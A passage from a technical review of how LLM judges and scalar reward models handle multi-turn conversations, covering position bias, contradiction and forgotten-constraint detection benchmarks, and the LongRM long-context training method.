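where s₀ is the average score of the safe dialogues and sᵢ the average at severity i. For dialogues with ℓ turns, the position bias at turn k is the sensitivity to a flaw in that turn minus the sensitivity to a flaw in turn 1:

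bias(ℓ, k) = sensitivity(ℓ, k) − sensitivity(ℓ, 1)

Suppose safe ten-turn dialogues score 0.80 on average. If the least noticeable flaws lower this average to 0.70 when placed in the first turn and to 0.40 when placed in the last, the sensitivities are 0.10 and 0.40, and the bias at turn 10 is 0.40 − 0.10 = +0.30. A positive value means that the judge lowers its score more for the late flaw than for the early one, and a negative value means the opposite. Ivry and Watanabe apply the same subtraction to what they call specificity, the share of pairs of severity levels that the judge puts in the right order.

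The text-only condition is the most relevant to reward models. Ivry and Watanabe compared flaws in the last turn with flaws in the first and averaged the size of the bias over dialogue lengths. The average was 0.310 for Llama-3.1-8B and about 0.029 for Qwen2-Audio. Both judges read the same exact transcripts with the same basic prompt. Llama's overall sensitivity, the average drop in score for the least noticeable flaws, was 0.457, so the location of the flaw made a difference about two-thirds as large. Qwen2-Audio's sensitivity was 0.229.

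When Qwen2-Audio also received the dialogue as audio, its position bias rose to 0.294, while its sensitivity barely changed. The researchers chose the best prompt for each condition, so the prompt changed too, and the audio may not be the only cause.

These averages ignore the sign of the bias, so they show that the position of a flaw can matter a great deal to a text-only judge, but not that late flaws count for more. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that long audio inputs may cause judges to give more weight to recent turns. This could explain the bias, but the averages don't establish it. In Appendix G, they compare intermediate turns with the first and again find large biases that vary with the type of input.

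Several features of the test could exaggerate the effect or hide it. There are only about a dozen dialogues of each length, and random variation always increases an average of absolute values. That variation probably can't explain most of Llama's 0.310, since Qwen2-Audio's figure on the same dialogues is much smaller. The dialogues also continue as if nothing had happened. A threat in turn 1 followed by nine calm turns may seem less serious than one that ends the conversation, so some of the difference could reflect a reasonable reading. A judge can also be stable because it hardly reacts to flaws at all. The paper's comparison table of six audio models lists Qwen2-Audio's text-only sensitivity as −0.015, which means its score wouldn't fall for the least noticeable flaws, wherever they appeared.

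The unsafe turns in this benchmark are bad in themselves, whereas the almond cake in the dessert example is bad because the user mentioned an allergy earlier. The flaw is always in the last reply, however far back the allergy was mentioned. To test the effect of that distance, researchers would have to move the sentence about the allergy from turn 1 to turn 10 or turn 19, without changing either recipe.

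Scoring each turn separately avoids the position effect but hides this kind of flaw. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) describes such a method, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 rates each chatbot reply seeing only the user message before it. The average of these ratings closely tracked ratings of whole conversations, but a judge that sees only a request for a dessert and a recipe for almond cake can't detect what is wrong with the recipe.

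### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

Developers sometimes save money by having a judge assess many items in a single conversation, which leaves its previous verdicts in the input. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested whether those verdicts influence the next one. Twelve language models answered yes-or-no questions about 63 items, such as whether a piece of code was ready for production or a meal was healthy. Each item came either on its own or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 answered questions about other items. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split, depending on the version.

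Adding earlier answers changed the model's most common verdict on an item in 15.3% of the comparisons with a fresh start. Five earlier answers had about the same effect as fifty. Relative to normal variation, the effect was roughly twice as strong on items where the model's verdict was very inconsistent even without a history.

The direction of the shift is less clear. Temkit concludes that the history pushes models towards "no", but by the paper's formula, the negative score after mostly "no" answers means that "no" became less common. In a follow-up on code review, both models that Temkit tested also became more likely to begin their replies with "Yes", whether the history was mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The share of changed verdicts is the same under either reading.

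Temkit also tested whether the position of the earlier answers matters. Two small models judged code after 50 questions, with five "no" answers at the start, at the end or spread throughout, and the other 45 answers evenly split. The average shifts were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38, which are statistically indistinguishable. These results don't rule out a recency effect, because the five "no" answers may have added nothing in any position, leaving no difference to detect. With 50 evenly split answers, the same models judging the same code shifted by −0.30 and −0.45, an average of −0.375.

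The content of the history has a clearer effect. When trivia questions replaced the 50 evaluations, GPT-4.1 Nano shifted by only −0.05, which could be chance, and Llama 3.2 3B by −0.18. An ordinary conversation about dinner is more like trivia than like a list of verdicts, so starting the judge afresh for each conversation, which is Temkit's main recommendation, should avoid most of this effect.

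### Credit for the last turn only

A scoring rule can make the last turn decisive even if the judge has no bias. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants on 718 conversations in which clinicians wrote the messages of users in a suicidal or self-harm crisis. Of these, 419 have more than one turn, and nearly all of those have exactly three. Three LLM judges check each conversation against a list of criteria, such as whether the assistant names a suitable crisis service. They see the whole conversation but give credit only for what the last reply does.

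Rein and colleagues argue that a user experiences the reply they receive, so advice in an earlier reply doesn't make up for its absence from the last one. This is debatable, because the user received the earlier replies too, and a phone number from one of them may still have been on the screen. The researchers examined 200 conversations in which the assistant had recognised the crisis but missed at least one of the required steps for finding help. In 21% of the multi-turn cases, an earlier reply had offered a way to get human help that the last reply left out.

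To compare the rules, the team rescored 41 multi-turn conversations and counted a criterion as met if any reply satisfied it. The exception was harmlessness, which every reply had to satisfy. They measured agreement with the majority verdict of three clinicians using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The last-turn rule had a kappa of 0.810 and raw agreement of 91.2%. Crediting any turn lowered kappa to 0.612 and raw agreement to 83.2%. It changed 202 of 1,500 verdicts, nearly all from "not met" to "met". The fall in raw agreement implies that about 160 of these changes created disagreements with the clinicians' verdicts and about 40 removed them.

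The clinicians had been told to grade only the last turn, so judges given the same instruction will naturally agree with them more. As Rein and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison shows that the judges applied the last-turn rule faithfully, not that the rule is right. Deciding between the two rules would require labels from people who hadn't been told to use either. The team had clinicians rate the safety of every turn, but their agreement was almost at chance, with a kappa of about 0.03, compared with 0.64 for the criteria on the last turn.

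When a reward model compares two final replies, crediting only the last turn and crediting any turn can both lead to a wrong comparison. Suppose the assistant warned in turn 7 that shop-bought biscuits may contain traces of nuts, and only one of two dessert recipes in turn 20 repeats the warning. The last-turn rule gives that recipe an extra point, even if the repetition is unnecessary. If any turn counts, both recipes get the point because they share the earlier conversation, so the criterion can't favour the one with the warning even when the user needs a reminder.

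### Recency in scalar reward models

The most direct evidence on scalar models comes from moving an error through a single long reply. *Long-form RewardBench* does this in one test, using generated replies of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens to 100 prompts. Each pair contains two copies of a reply, one with a false or harmful statement inserted and the other with an accurate or harmless counterpart at the same place. There is one insertion point for every 1,000 tokens, and the test has 7,200 pairs. A model passes if it prefers the copy without the error.

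GPT-4o, an LLM judge, became less accurate as replies got longer and was least accurate when the error was in the middle. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a scalar model, was much less affected by length but was more accurate when the error was near the end. A training experiment also suggests that length affects scalar models less. When several models were trained on replies from four different length ranges, the scalar models' accuracy on the benchmark hardly depended on the range, whereas the generative models tended to do better after training on longer replies.

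The team suspects that the scalar model learned to give more weight to the end of a reply from training pairs, which differ only after the shared prompt. Reading the score from the last token could have the same effect, because an early error has to influence the score across thousands of later tokens. If either explanation is right, the model would probably also have trouble with early turns. But the test covers only one scalar model and only positions within the reply being scored, so it doesn't show whether the model would overlook a user's message from turn 1.

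Other scalar models don't share a consistent preference for what comes last. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on multiple-choice questions, varying the position of the correct option. All five showed a significant position bias, with deviations of 2% to 28%. An older DeBERTa-based model strongly favoured the last option. The other four each favoured at least one position, but with no common direction.

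Fein and colleagues could reduce the bias without retraining. They averaged the final hidden states of examples that differed in position, took the difference between the averages as a direction p of length 1, and removed it from each new hidden state h:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

This method significantly reduced the variation between positions in three of the five models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. At least part of the bias in those models is therefore a simple signal in the hidden state, separate from most of what they use to judge quality. The options formed a short list, though, and it is unknown whether the method would work for a bias across turns.

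Scalar models could also learn a position bias from human labels. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) summarises psychological research in which early impressions weigh heavily on an overall judgment, and recent information does too when people judge straight away. In *PRISM-X* (2026), an error in an assistant's first turn lowered people's ratings by 55 points, compared with 8 points for a later error. These errors appear to be failed outputs, which may have left people with little to rate, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary mistakes. Both findings concern ratings of whole conversations, but final-turn pairs are more common in training data.

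Researchers have not established that scalar reward models in general have a recency bias. One model is better at spotting errors near the end of a long reply, and another favours the last option in a list, but neither result comes from moving a flaw or a constraint between turns. Researchers have run that kind of test on LLM judges, but the judges differ too much from one another to suggest what a scalar model would do.

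## Whether judges notice contradictions and forgotten instructions

A judge needs to read the earlier turns to catch two kinds of failure. In one, a reply contradicts an earlier reply, such as the dessert plan that gets the time of the main course wrong. In the other, a reply drops an early constraint, as the almond cake recipe does. A judge can often rank AMULET's pairs without the earlier turns, using only the last request.

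In *RankJudge* (2026), Tang, Liu and colleagues, a different group from the LongRM team, tested 21 LLM judges on conversations that include both failures.

### One flaw in one turn

Each RankJudge item has two conversations about the same document, which is a machine-learning paper, a biomedical text or a company's annual report. GPT-5.5 plans both conversations turn by turn and then writes them. In one, the assistant makes no clear mistake. In the other, a single reply has one of seven flaws:

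- it contradicts an earlier reply
- it violates an instruction from early in the conversation
- it evades the question
- it buries the answer in a muddled structure
- it invents an answer that the document doesn't contain
- it answers an ambiguous question without asking what the user meant
- it refuses a question that the document answers

The flaws are meant to be subtle. A contradiction might change "primary factor" to "one of several factors". The forgotten instructions concern content, such as a request to discuss only certain results. Each violation has to be partial or have a plausible excuse. The team ruled out formatting instructions because a judge could spot those violations too easily. That excludes the 80-word limit in the dessert conversation, though the allergy might qualify.

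The two conversations differ throughout in their questions and wording, so the judge can't find the flaw by looking for the one passage that differs. The good conversation still contains the same kind of challenge. If the flaw is a forgotten instruction, for example, the user in the good conversation also gives an early instruction, but the assistant follows it.

GPT-5.5 then checks whether the plan could produce a natural conversation with this flaw and whether the flaw appears only in the planned turn. It also compares the factual claims in all the other replies with the document. After these checks, Tang and colleagues removed the pairs that all 21 judges got right or all got wrong, then those that failed a human audit, and finally the hardest 5%, which were the most likely to have wrong labels.

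| Pairs left after each step | All types | Contradiction | Forgotten instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 1,200 | 132 | 147 |
| Coherence check | 1,194 | 131 | 144 |
| Adherence check | 1,031 | 117 | 143 |
| Grounding check | 821 | 96 | 86 |
| Removal of unanimous results | 703 | 94 | 80 |
| Human audit | 686 | 92 | 80 |
| Removal of the hardest 5% | 652 | 88 | 79 |

The audit found wrong or ambiguous labels in 17 of the 120 pairs it covered. Eleven of these were ambiguous-question pairs, two were contradictions and none were forgotten instructions. The labels for contradictions and forgotten instructions therefore look fairly reliable, although a random sample of this size would include only about 15 pairs of each.

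These conversations are probably much shorter than the dessert example. The paper gives no average length, but the pair it prints in full has three turns and about 200 to 300 words per conversation. With three turns, at most one turn separates an instruction in turn 1 from its violation. The judge also reads the source document, which adds tokens but no turns.

### The ranking

The prompt tells the judge that exactly one reply is flawed and defines the seven types of flaw. The judge gets credit only if it correctly names the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. In a three-turn conversation, random guessing would succeed 1 time in 42 (2.4%).

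The team ranked the judges with the Bradley-Terry model, treating each item as a contest between a judge and a pair of conversations. The judge wins if it gets full credit. The ratings use the Elo scale, familiar from chess, and a judge with rating R facing a pair with difficulty D has an estimated chance of

P(full credit) = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − R) / 400))

The paper gives the median difficulty for four types. Unnecessary refusals and invented answers are the easiest, at 849. Muddled answers are at 1475, and ambiguous questions are the hardest, at 1525. The medians for contradictions and forgotten instructions lie somewhere between 849 and 1475. The last two columns of the table convert those limits into percentages.

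| Judge | Elo | Full credit at difficulty 849 | Full credit at difficulty 1475 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | >99 | 94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1867 | >99 | 91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1724 | 99 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1713 | 99 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1706 | 99 | 79 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1695 | 99 | 78 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 1671 | 99 | 76 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1637 | 99 | 72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1631 | 99 | 71 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 1571 | 98 | 63 |
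| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 98 | 55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1505 | 98 | 54 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 1444 | 97 | 46 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 1422 | 96 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 1373 | 95 | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1342 | 94 | 32 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1307 | 93 | 28 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 1184 | 87 | 16 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 906 | 58 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 867 | 53 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 | 38 | 2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro should therefore get full credit on a typical contradiction or forgotten instruction at least 94% of the time. The range for Opus 4.7, in the middle of the ranking, is 55% to 98%, which is too wide to be very informative. These are estimates from a fitted model, not measured accuracies. Layer 6 AI's *RankJudge* project page describes Elo as "meaningful only as a ranking", and the ratings exclude all pairs on which the judges were unanimous.

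After the automatic checks, all the judges got the same result on only 2 of 96 pairs with contradictions and 6 of 86 with forgotten instructions. On nearly all the others, at least one judge fully identified the flaw and at least one didn't.

### What a low rating means

A judge that notices the problem can still get no credit if it puts the problem in the wrong category. In the example the paper prints in full, gpt-oss-20b picked the better conversation and the right turn but called an unnecessary refusal "evasion". Weak judges often made this kind of mistake. Evasion accounts for about 17% of the true labels, but the most biased judge overused it by 41.6 percentage points, which implies it chose evasion for about 58% of pairs. The lowest-ranked judges also labelled many contradictions as evasion. Gemini 3.1 Pro's use of each category was within two percentage points of the true share.

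This default sometimes helps. On one pair where the flaw really was evasion, gpt-oss-20b got full credit while GPT-5.5 preferred the wrong conversation. Of the 21 judges, 17 picked the better conversation on that pair, but only 13 got full credit. The ratings therefore understate how useful some judges would be to a developer who only needs to know which conversation is better. Dropping the flaw type from the scoring rule barely changed the judges' ranking, but the paper doesn't report how often each judge picked the better conversation overall.

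The ranking also favours the model that wrote the conversations. When the team had Opus 4.7 write a smaller set, Opus rose from 11th place to 3rd and GPT-5.5 fell from 2nd to 7th. The other 19 judges stayed in nearly the same order, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on both sets. A developer who tests a judge on conversations the judge itself wrote will probably overestimate it.

The team also tried to improve Opus 4.7 with four new prompts, because it had ranked below the smaller Sonnet 4.6. The prompts added hints about easily confused categories, a requirement to compare candidate categories, decision rules, and a list of diagnostic questions. None of them made Opus 4.7 as accurate as Sonnet 4.6 or the older Opus 4.6.

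Tang and colleagues conclude that prompting can't close a gap in capability, but they offer a narrower explanation, that Opus 4.7 sets the length of its own thinking and averaged only 549 tokens per pair, compared with 1,723 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They left thinking at the default setting, so more thinking might have helped where new prompts didn't. Several of the prompts included specific advice on contradictions, but none included any on forgotten instructions.

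### Accuracy on contradictions alone

*SKG-Eval* (2026) tested how well GPT-4o detects contradictions and drifts in meaning. GPT-4o's average F1 score rose from 47.8 when it saw one turn to 60.4 when it saw the conversation history, but it still made many errors.

*VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) found a large gap between judges in detecting replies that contradict an earlier turn. GPT-5 had an F1 score of 89.1 and Llama-3.1-8B had 67.0. Llama found 94.4% of the contradictions, but only 51.9% of the dialogues it flagged contained one. If half the dialogues contain a contradiction, flagging every dialogue would give an F1 score of 66.7, almost the same as Llama's.

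The VISTA method splits each reply into separate claims and checks them against a source text and a running list of claims from earlier turns. Adding the dialogue to this check raised VISTA's F1 score with GPT-5 by 61.2 points, so the list was evidently a poor substitute for the conversation.

### The argument that checking is easy

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about judges in *Locomo-Plus*. Their benchmark tests whether assistants remember implicit constraints in long dialogues. In one example, a user preparing for an exam wants to avoid distractions and, much later, asks whether to start a new TV series. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best assistant, handled only 26.1% of such cases correctly, compared with 71.8% of factual questions about the dialogues.

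An LLM judge decides whether each reply respects the constraint. Li and colleagues argue that making this judgment is substantially easier than writing a reply that respects the constraint. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same argument about checking a reply for consistency with a fixed reference. In the *Locomo-Plus* experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash had agreement scores of 0.801 and 0.820 with two human annotators, and the two annotators' agreement score with each other was 0.903.

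This is fairly good agreement, but the paper doesn't report it separately for constraints. A second test compared the scores that two judges gave six assistants, which differed by 0.7 to 3.3 points. Those scores match the assistants' averages on the factual questions almost exactly, so this test apparently didn't cover constraints. The paper examines only one disagreement between the judge and the annotators, and it is also factual, about the date of a charity race.

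The judge also has an advantage over the assistant, because its prompt includes the user's earlier remark as "evidence". The assistant has to find that remark in a long dialogue and identify it as relevant. The experiment therefore compares finding and applying a constraint with checking one that the prompt supplies. An assistant would probably also do much better if its prompt repeated the nut allergy right before the dessert request.

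The standard for a correct reply is also lenient, because a reply passes if it "explicitly acknowledges or adapts to" the earlier remark. Taken literally, this could allow a reply that mentions the nut allergy and then recommends almond cake.

### Finding a constraint and checking it

Suppose a judge finds the relevant constraint with probability f. Once it has found the constraint, it ranks the two replies correctly with probability k, and otherwise with probability g. Its accuracy is then

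accuracy = f · k + (1 − f) · g

If a judge finds the constraint in 30% of conversations, is right 95% of the time when it does, and guesses otherwise, its overall accuracy is 63.5%. In the dessert example, its accuracy when it misses the constraint (g) could be far below 50%, because the almond recipe looks better to a judge that has missed the allergy. If g is 10%, overall accuracy falls to 35.5%.

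*Locomo-Plus* sets f to 1 by giving the judge the constraint. A rubric can do the same. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), for example, one criterion mentions a shellfish allergy from turn 1. *RankJudge* requires the judge to find the flaw, but provides a list of possible types and the fact that there is only one flaw. *Locomo-Plus* and *RankJudge* don't conflict. Tang and colleagues even use the same argument as Li and colleagues to justify letting GPT-5.5 check its own conversations, since the checker knows which flaw should be where.

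*CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives judges a whole document of rules for a customer-service agent. For each reply, the judges have to decide which rule applies and whether the reply breaks it. Its 318 dialogues average 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations.

| Test | What the judge receives | What it has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| *Locomo-Plus* | The user's earlier remark | Whether the reply takes it into account |
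| *CompliBench* | All the rules and the dialogue | Which rule applies to each reply, and whether the reply breaks it |
| *RankJudge* | Two conversations, their source and seven possible flaws | Which conversation is worse, in which turn, and why |
| An ordinary preference pair | The history and two replies | Whether any earlier turn matters, and how |

GPT-5 detected 78% to 84% of the violations, depending on the industry, and Gemini 3 Pro detected 91% to 95%. GPT-5 got every rule and every verdict right in only 28% to 47% of dialogues. This measure is harsh for long dialogues, because a judge that is right on 93% of turns would get only about 30% of 17-turn dialogues entirely right if its errors were independent.

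Much of the difficulty in detecting violations lies in finding the rule that applies. Yang and colleagues manually reviewed 256 violations that GPT-5 had missed and found that it had matched the reply to the wrong rule in 180. If naming the right rule fixed all of those errors, GPT-5's average detection rate would rise from about 81% to 94%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the team selected violations that another judge had missed even with the exact rule in its prompt.

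A judge that misses an earlier turn can also flag a violation that didn't happen. In one dialogue, a caller asked the agent to email some documents, and the agent later asked for an email address. GPT-5 marked this as a violation because the agent hadn't asked whether the caller preferred email or text message.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,400 airline-industry examples with reasoning written by GPT-5. Its detection rate rose from 26–32% to 87–89%, including on healthcare and insurance dialogues, which weren't in its training data. An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore learn this task, at least when the violations come from the same generator as its training examples.

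### The evidence on scalar reward models

*CompliBench* also tested four scalar reward models. The team gave each model the conversation up to a reply and counted a positive score as "compliant" and a negative one as "violation". The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three industries.

| Scalar reward model | Compliant replies | Violations | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
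| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 95.7 | 43.0 | 69.4 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 51.9 | 84.8 | 68.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 88.1 | 33.4 | 60.8 |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 20.3 | 92.4 | 56.3 |

Yang and colleagues suggest that reward models do badly because they are trained on single-turn preferences. The scoring method is at least as likely a cause. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so a model that scores nearly everything above zero will appear to miss violations even if it consistently scores them lower than compliant replies. The paper also mentions only the conversation as input for this test. If the models didn't receive the rules, they had no basis for identifying violations.

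The five generative reward models averaged 55% to 69% on the same measure. They could give an explicit verdict, so the lack of a zero point doesn't explain their results. But they judged each reply individually and may have lacked the earlier turns that some of the rules depend on.

*RankJudge* provides even less direct evidence on reward models, because the team excluded specially trained judges. In one side experiment, which is closer to how a scalar model works, the judges rated each conversation from 1 to 10 without seeing the other one in the pair. On 100 pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the good conversations more than four points higher on average, while the gap for the three weakest judges was less than one point. However, these were still LLM judges, and their prompts listed possible flaws.

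The original pairs wouldn't suit a scalar reward model, because it can't identify the turn or type of a flaw and its scores for conversations with different user messages aren't comparable. A fair test would keep the history the same and change only the last reply. Tang and colleagues avoided pairs that differ in only one place because a judge given both versions can find the difference by comparing them. A scalar model can't do this because it scores each version separately.

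## Training reward models on long contexts

Developers train most reward models on short inputs, even when the underlying language model can take much longer ones. Tang and colleagues, who built Long-RewardBench, also developed LongRM, a method for training reward models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The method labels each training example while the context is short, then lengthens the context.

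### A longer window is not enough

The team first tried two standard methods to extend the context window of Con-J-7B, a generative reward model, from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens.

One method, YaRN, changes how the network represents positions. Con-J encodes a token's position as a set of rotations, some fast and some slow. At token 100,000, the slow rotations reach angles that its training never covered. YaRN compresses them to bring distant positions back into the range covered in training. It largely leaves the fast rotations alone because they distinguish neighbouring words. The other method is fine-tuning on long examples.

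Both methods raised accuracy on Long-RewardBench a little but clearly lowered it on the short inputs of RewardBench. Con-J's context window wasn't its only problem, since it had already done badly on inputs well inside its limit. The fine-tuning was also a weak alternative because, according to the paper's appendix, it brought examples to the target length by adding blank tokens or cutting text. Blank tokens give the model nothing to search through, and cutting can remove the passage that justifies the label. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that fine-tuning on better long examples would work.

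*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five language models on maths, question answering and coding. Their performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, although they could retrieve all the relevant information and the input was well within their stated limits. Performance fell by a similar amount even when the evidence was right before the question. The paper suggests having the model recite the evidence before it answers. A generative reward model could do that, but a scalar one can't because it doesn't generate text.

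### Label first, pad later

LongRM has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which a generative reward model learns to imitate judgments that a stronger model made under easier conditions:

1. Weaker language models answer questions about long contexts that mix relevant passages with distracting ones. Their replies vary in quality.
2. The team keeps the passages that matter for judging a reply and sets the rest aside.
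3. A strong model reads only those passages, the question, a reference answer and the reply. It writes an analysis and a score from 0 to 10.
4. The team puts the other passages back until the context reaches its target length, and keeps the analysis and score unchanged.
5. The reward model learns to produce the same analysis and score from the full context.

The strong model judges the short version because even strong models are unreliable judges at 128,000 tokens. Suppose step 2 keeps everything relevant in 95% of examples, and the strong model judges 95% of those correctly and guesses on the other examples. About 93% of the labels are then correct, far more than a judge with 65% accuracy on the full contexts would get right.

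For document questions, the strong model also gets a guide describing replies that score 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The team leaves this guide out of the training prompt, so the reward model has to learn the standard from examples.

*LongPO* (2025) uses the same difference between short and long inputs to train models that answer questions. A model answers a question once from a short excerpt and once from the whole document, and training treats the answer from the excerpt as the preferred one.

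### Padding the dessert conversation

In the dessert conversation, the short version would contain turn 1, with the nut allergy and the word limit, and turn 20, with the request and a candidate recipe. It is 360 tokens long when the candidate is the posset. The strong model is very unlikely to miss the allergy in so short a text, so it gives the almond cake a low score and the posset a high one. Putting turns 2 to 19 back adds 3,240 tokens, and the long version keeps the short version's scores. The reward model then has to reach the same judgment with eighteen turns between the allergy and the request. This is still short by LongRM's standards, because a conversation like this would need about 700 turns to fill 128,000 tokens.

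The label stays correct only if the restored turns don't affect how good the response is. Suppose the user said in turn 9 that they had gone vegan. Posset contains cream, so neither recipe is suitable. If step 2 leaves out turn 9, the strong model gives the posset a high score. Padding then restores turn 9, and the example trains the reward model to ignore that turn.

Finding the relevant passages is easier for document questions, where the strong model's prompt includes "key clues" that support the answer. Nobody marks such clues in an ordinary conversation, and simple matching may miss them. *LOGO* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method for training answering models, ranked passages by how many named entities they shared with the question. A request for a dessert and a sentence about a nut allergy share no named entities, so this ranking could miss the connection.

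Developers could avoid the search by adding the constraint themselves, because they would then know where it is. They could also add a second copy of the conversation with the allergy removed and the ranking reversed. LongRM's published recipe has no such step.

### A vote among reward models

The second stage is meant to stop the reward model from writing explanations that contradict its verdicts. In this stage, the model trains on preference pairs made of two judgments instead of two replies.

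To create the chosen and rejected judgments, several strong reward models score each reply separately and explain their scores. Scoring replies one at a time is meant to make each explanation match its score, without influence from the other candidate. The team then groups the scores by agreement and discards cases without a clear consensus. An explanation that fits the consensus becomes the chosen judgment, and those from the judgments that agree least become the rejected ones.

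In the almond cake example, the chosen judgment might point out the allergy and give a score of 1. One rejected judgment might praise the detailed method and give a 9, and another might mention the allergy but still give an 8.

### The LOGO loss

LongRM takes its second-stage loss from *LOGO*. In the notation used for Bradley-Terry training, it is

loss = −log σ( β · ℓ(J⁺) − β · (1/V) · Σⱼ ℓ(Jⱼ⁻) − γ )

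with

ℓ(J) = log π(J | q, c, R) / |J|

Here q is the question, c is the full context and R is the set of replies. J⁺ is the chosen judgment, and J₁⁻ to J_V⁻ are the rejected ones. The reward model writes judgment J with probability π(J | q, c, R), and ℓ(J) is the average log-probability of J's tokens. Dividing by the length |J| matters because a long explanation has a lower total probability than a short one, even if every word is equally likely.

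LongRM uses two rejected judgments for each chosen one (V = 2) and averages their values. *LOGO* introduced the use of several rejected examples because a model can go wrong in many ways on a long context, and no reliable detector could identify the most typical error. The factor β controls how strongly the gap between the chosen and rejected values affects the loss, and γ is a margin by which the chosen value should be higher.

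Suppose the chosen judgment averages −0.8 per token and the rejected ones average −1.0 and −1.4, for a mean of −1.2. With β = 2.5 and γ = 0.5, the value inside σ is 2.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the loss is 0.47. Without the margin, the loss would be 0.31. The margin therefore raises the loss on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, so training pushes harder to separate them further.

The LongRM paper's main text swaps the values of β and γ given in its appendix. The appendix is almost certainly right. The chosen judgment meets the margin when its average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected judgment's by γ/β. With the appendix's values, this difference is 0.2, which makes the chosen judgment's tokens on average 1.2 times as probable as the rejected one's. With the values swapped, the difference would be 5, making them 148 times as probable, which is hardly achievable when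 both explanations are fluent.

A second loss term, with a weight of 0.05, encourages a higher probability for the chosen judgment itself. The main loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected judgments, so it could fall even while both became less likely. Unlike direct preference optimisation, the method needs no frozen second copy of the model. This saves memory, which is scarce when each example has up to 131,072 tokens. Training one model took at most 36 hours on eight A100 processors.

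### Gains on long and short inputs

The table shows accuracy (%) before and after both stages. The middle column, calculated from the per-task results, covers only the 1,000 choices between two replies.

| Model | Long-RewardBench average | Choices between two replies | RewardBench (short inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J-7B | 27.5 → 43.7 | 38.4 → 59.1 | 84.4 → 84.3 |
| Selene-Mini-8B | 32.8 → 37.8 | 56.7 → 63.0 | 82.1 → 82.4 |
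| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.0 → 40.5 | 46.3 → 60.3 | 70.6 → 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.3 → 43.9 | 41.5 → 60.6 | 81.5 → 78.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, untrained | 40.9 | about 59 | 88.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, untrained | 42.7 | 63.9 | 84.1 |

The paper apparently lists the task scores of several untrained models, including Con-J and Qwen3-8B, under the wrong headings. Their percentages fit the number of items per task, and produce the published averages, only if the tasks are in alphabetical order, which the middle column uses. The published figures for these models therefore don't directly show changes on single tasks.

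Qwen3-8B and Con-J overtake both large models on the overall average, but the averages are low. Qwen3-8B rises from 6.2 points below the 37.5% random-guessing baseline to 6.4 points above it, and Selene-Mini ends only 0.3 points above it. With partial credit for rankings, the baseline would be about 43.4%, and even Qwen3-8B would beat it by only half a point.

The results for choices between two replies are easier to interpret. Qwen3-8B gains 19 points on them, but the first 8.5 only bring it up to chance, and a model could gain that much just by learning to write a readable verdict. The remaining 10.6 points must reflect better judgment. Qwen2.5-72B, which had no special training, still scores higher than Qwen3-8B on these choices, so Qwen3-8B's higher average comes from the ranking tasks.

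The gains also depend on length.

| Model | 4K | 8K | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J-7B | 65.4 → 65.4 | 55.0 → 55.4 | 16.8 → 48.2 | 0.8 → 73.9 |
| Selene-Mini-8B | 58.0 → 64.1 | 58.0 → 53.4 | 56.0 → 58.4 | 57.0 → 81.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.5 → 62.7 | 50.3 → 52.4 | 37.2 → 54.7 | 49.6 → 80.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9 → 60.3 | 48.2 → 51.8 | 23.4 → 53.3 | 25.2 → 87.0 |

The largest improvements are at 128,000 tokens, where the tasks seem easier. At 8,000 tokens, none of the four trained models is clearly better than guessing. The dessert conversation is in the shortest band, where Con-J doesn't improve and the others gain 6 to 14 points.

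Three of the four models keep their accuracy on short inputs. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, loses 3.4 points overall on RewardBench and 5.2 on reasoning, although the second stage consists mostly of ordinary short examples. According to the paper, 80,000 of that stage's 86,300 examples come from two general preference datasets.

Tang and colleagues didn't compare their labels with labels that the same strong model made on full contexts. Their results therefore show that the method as a whole helps, but not how much of the gain comes from labelling before padding.

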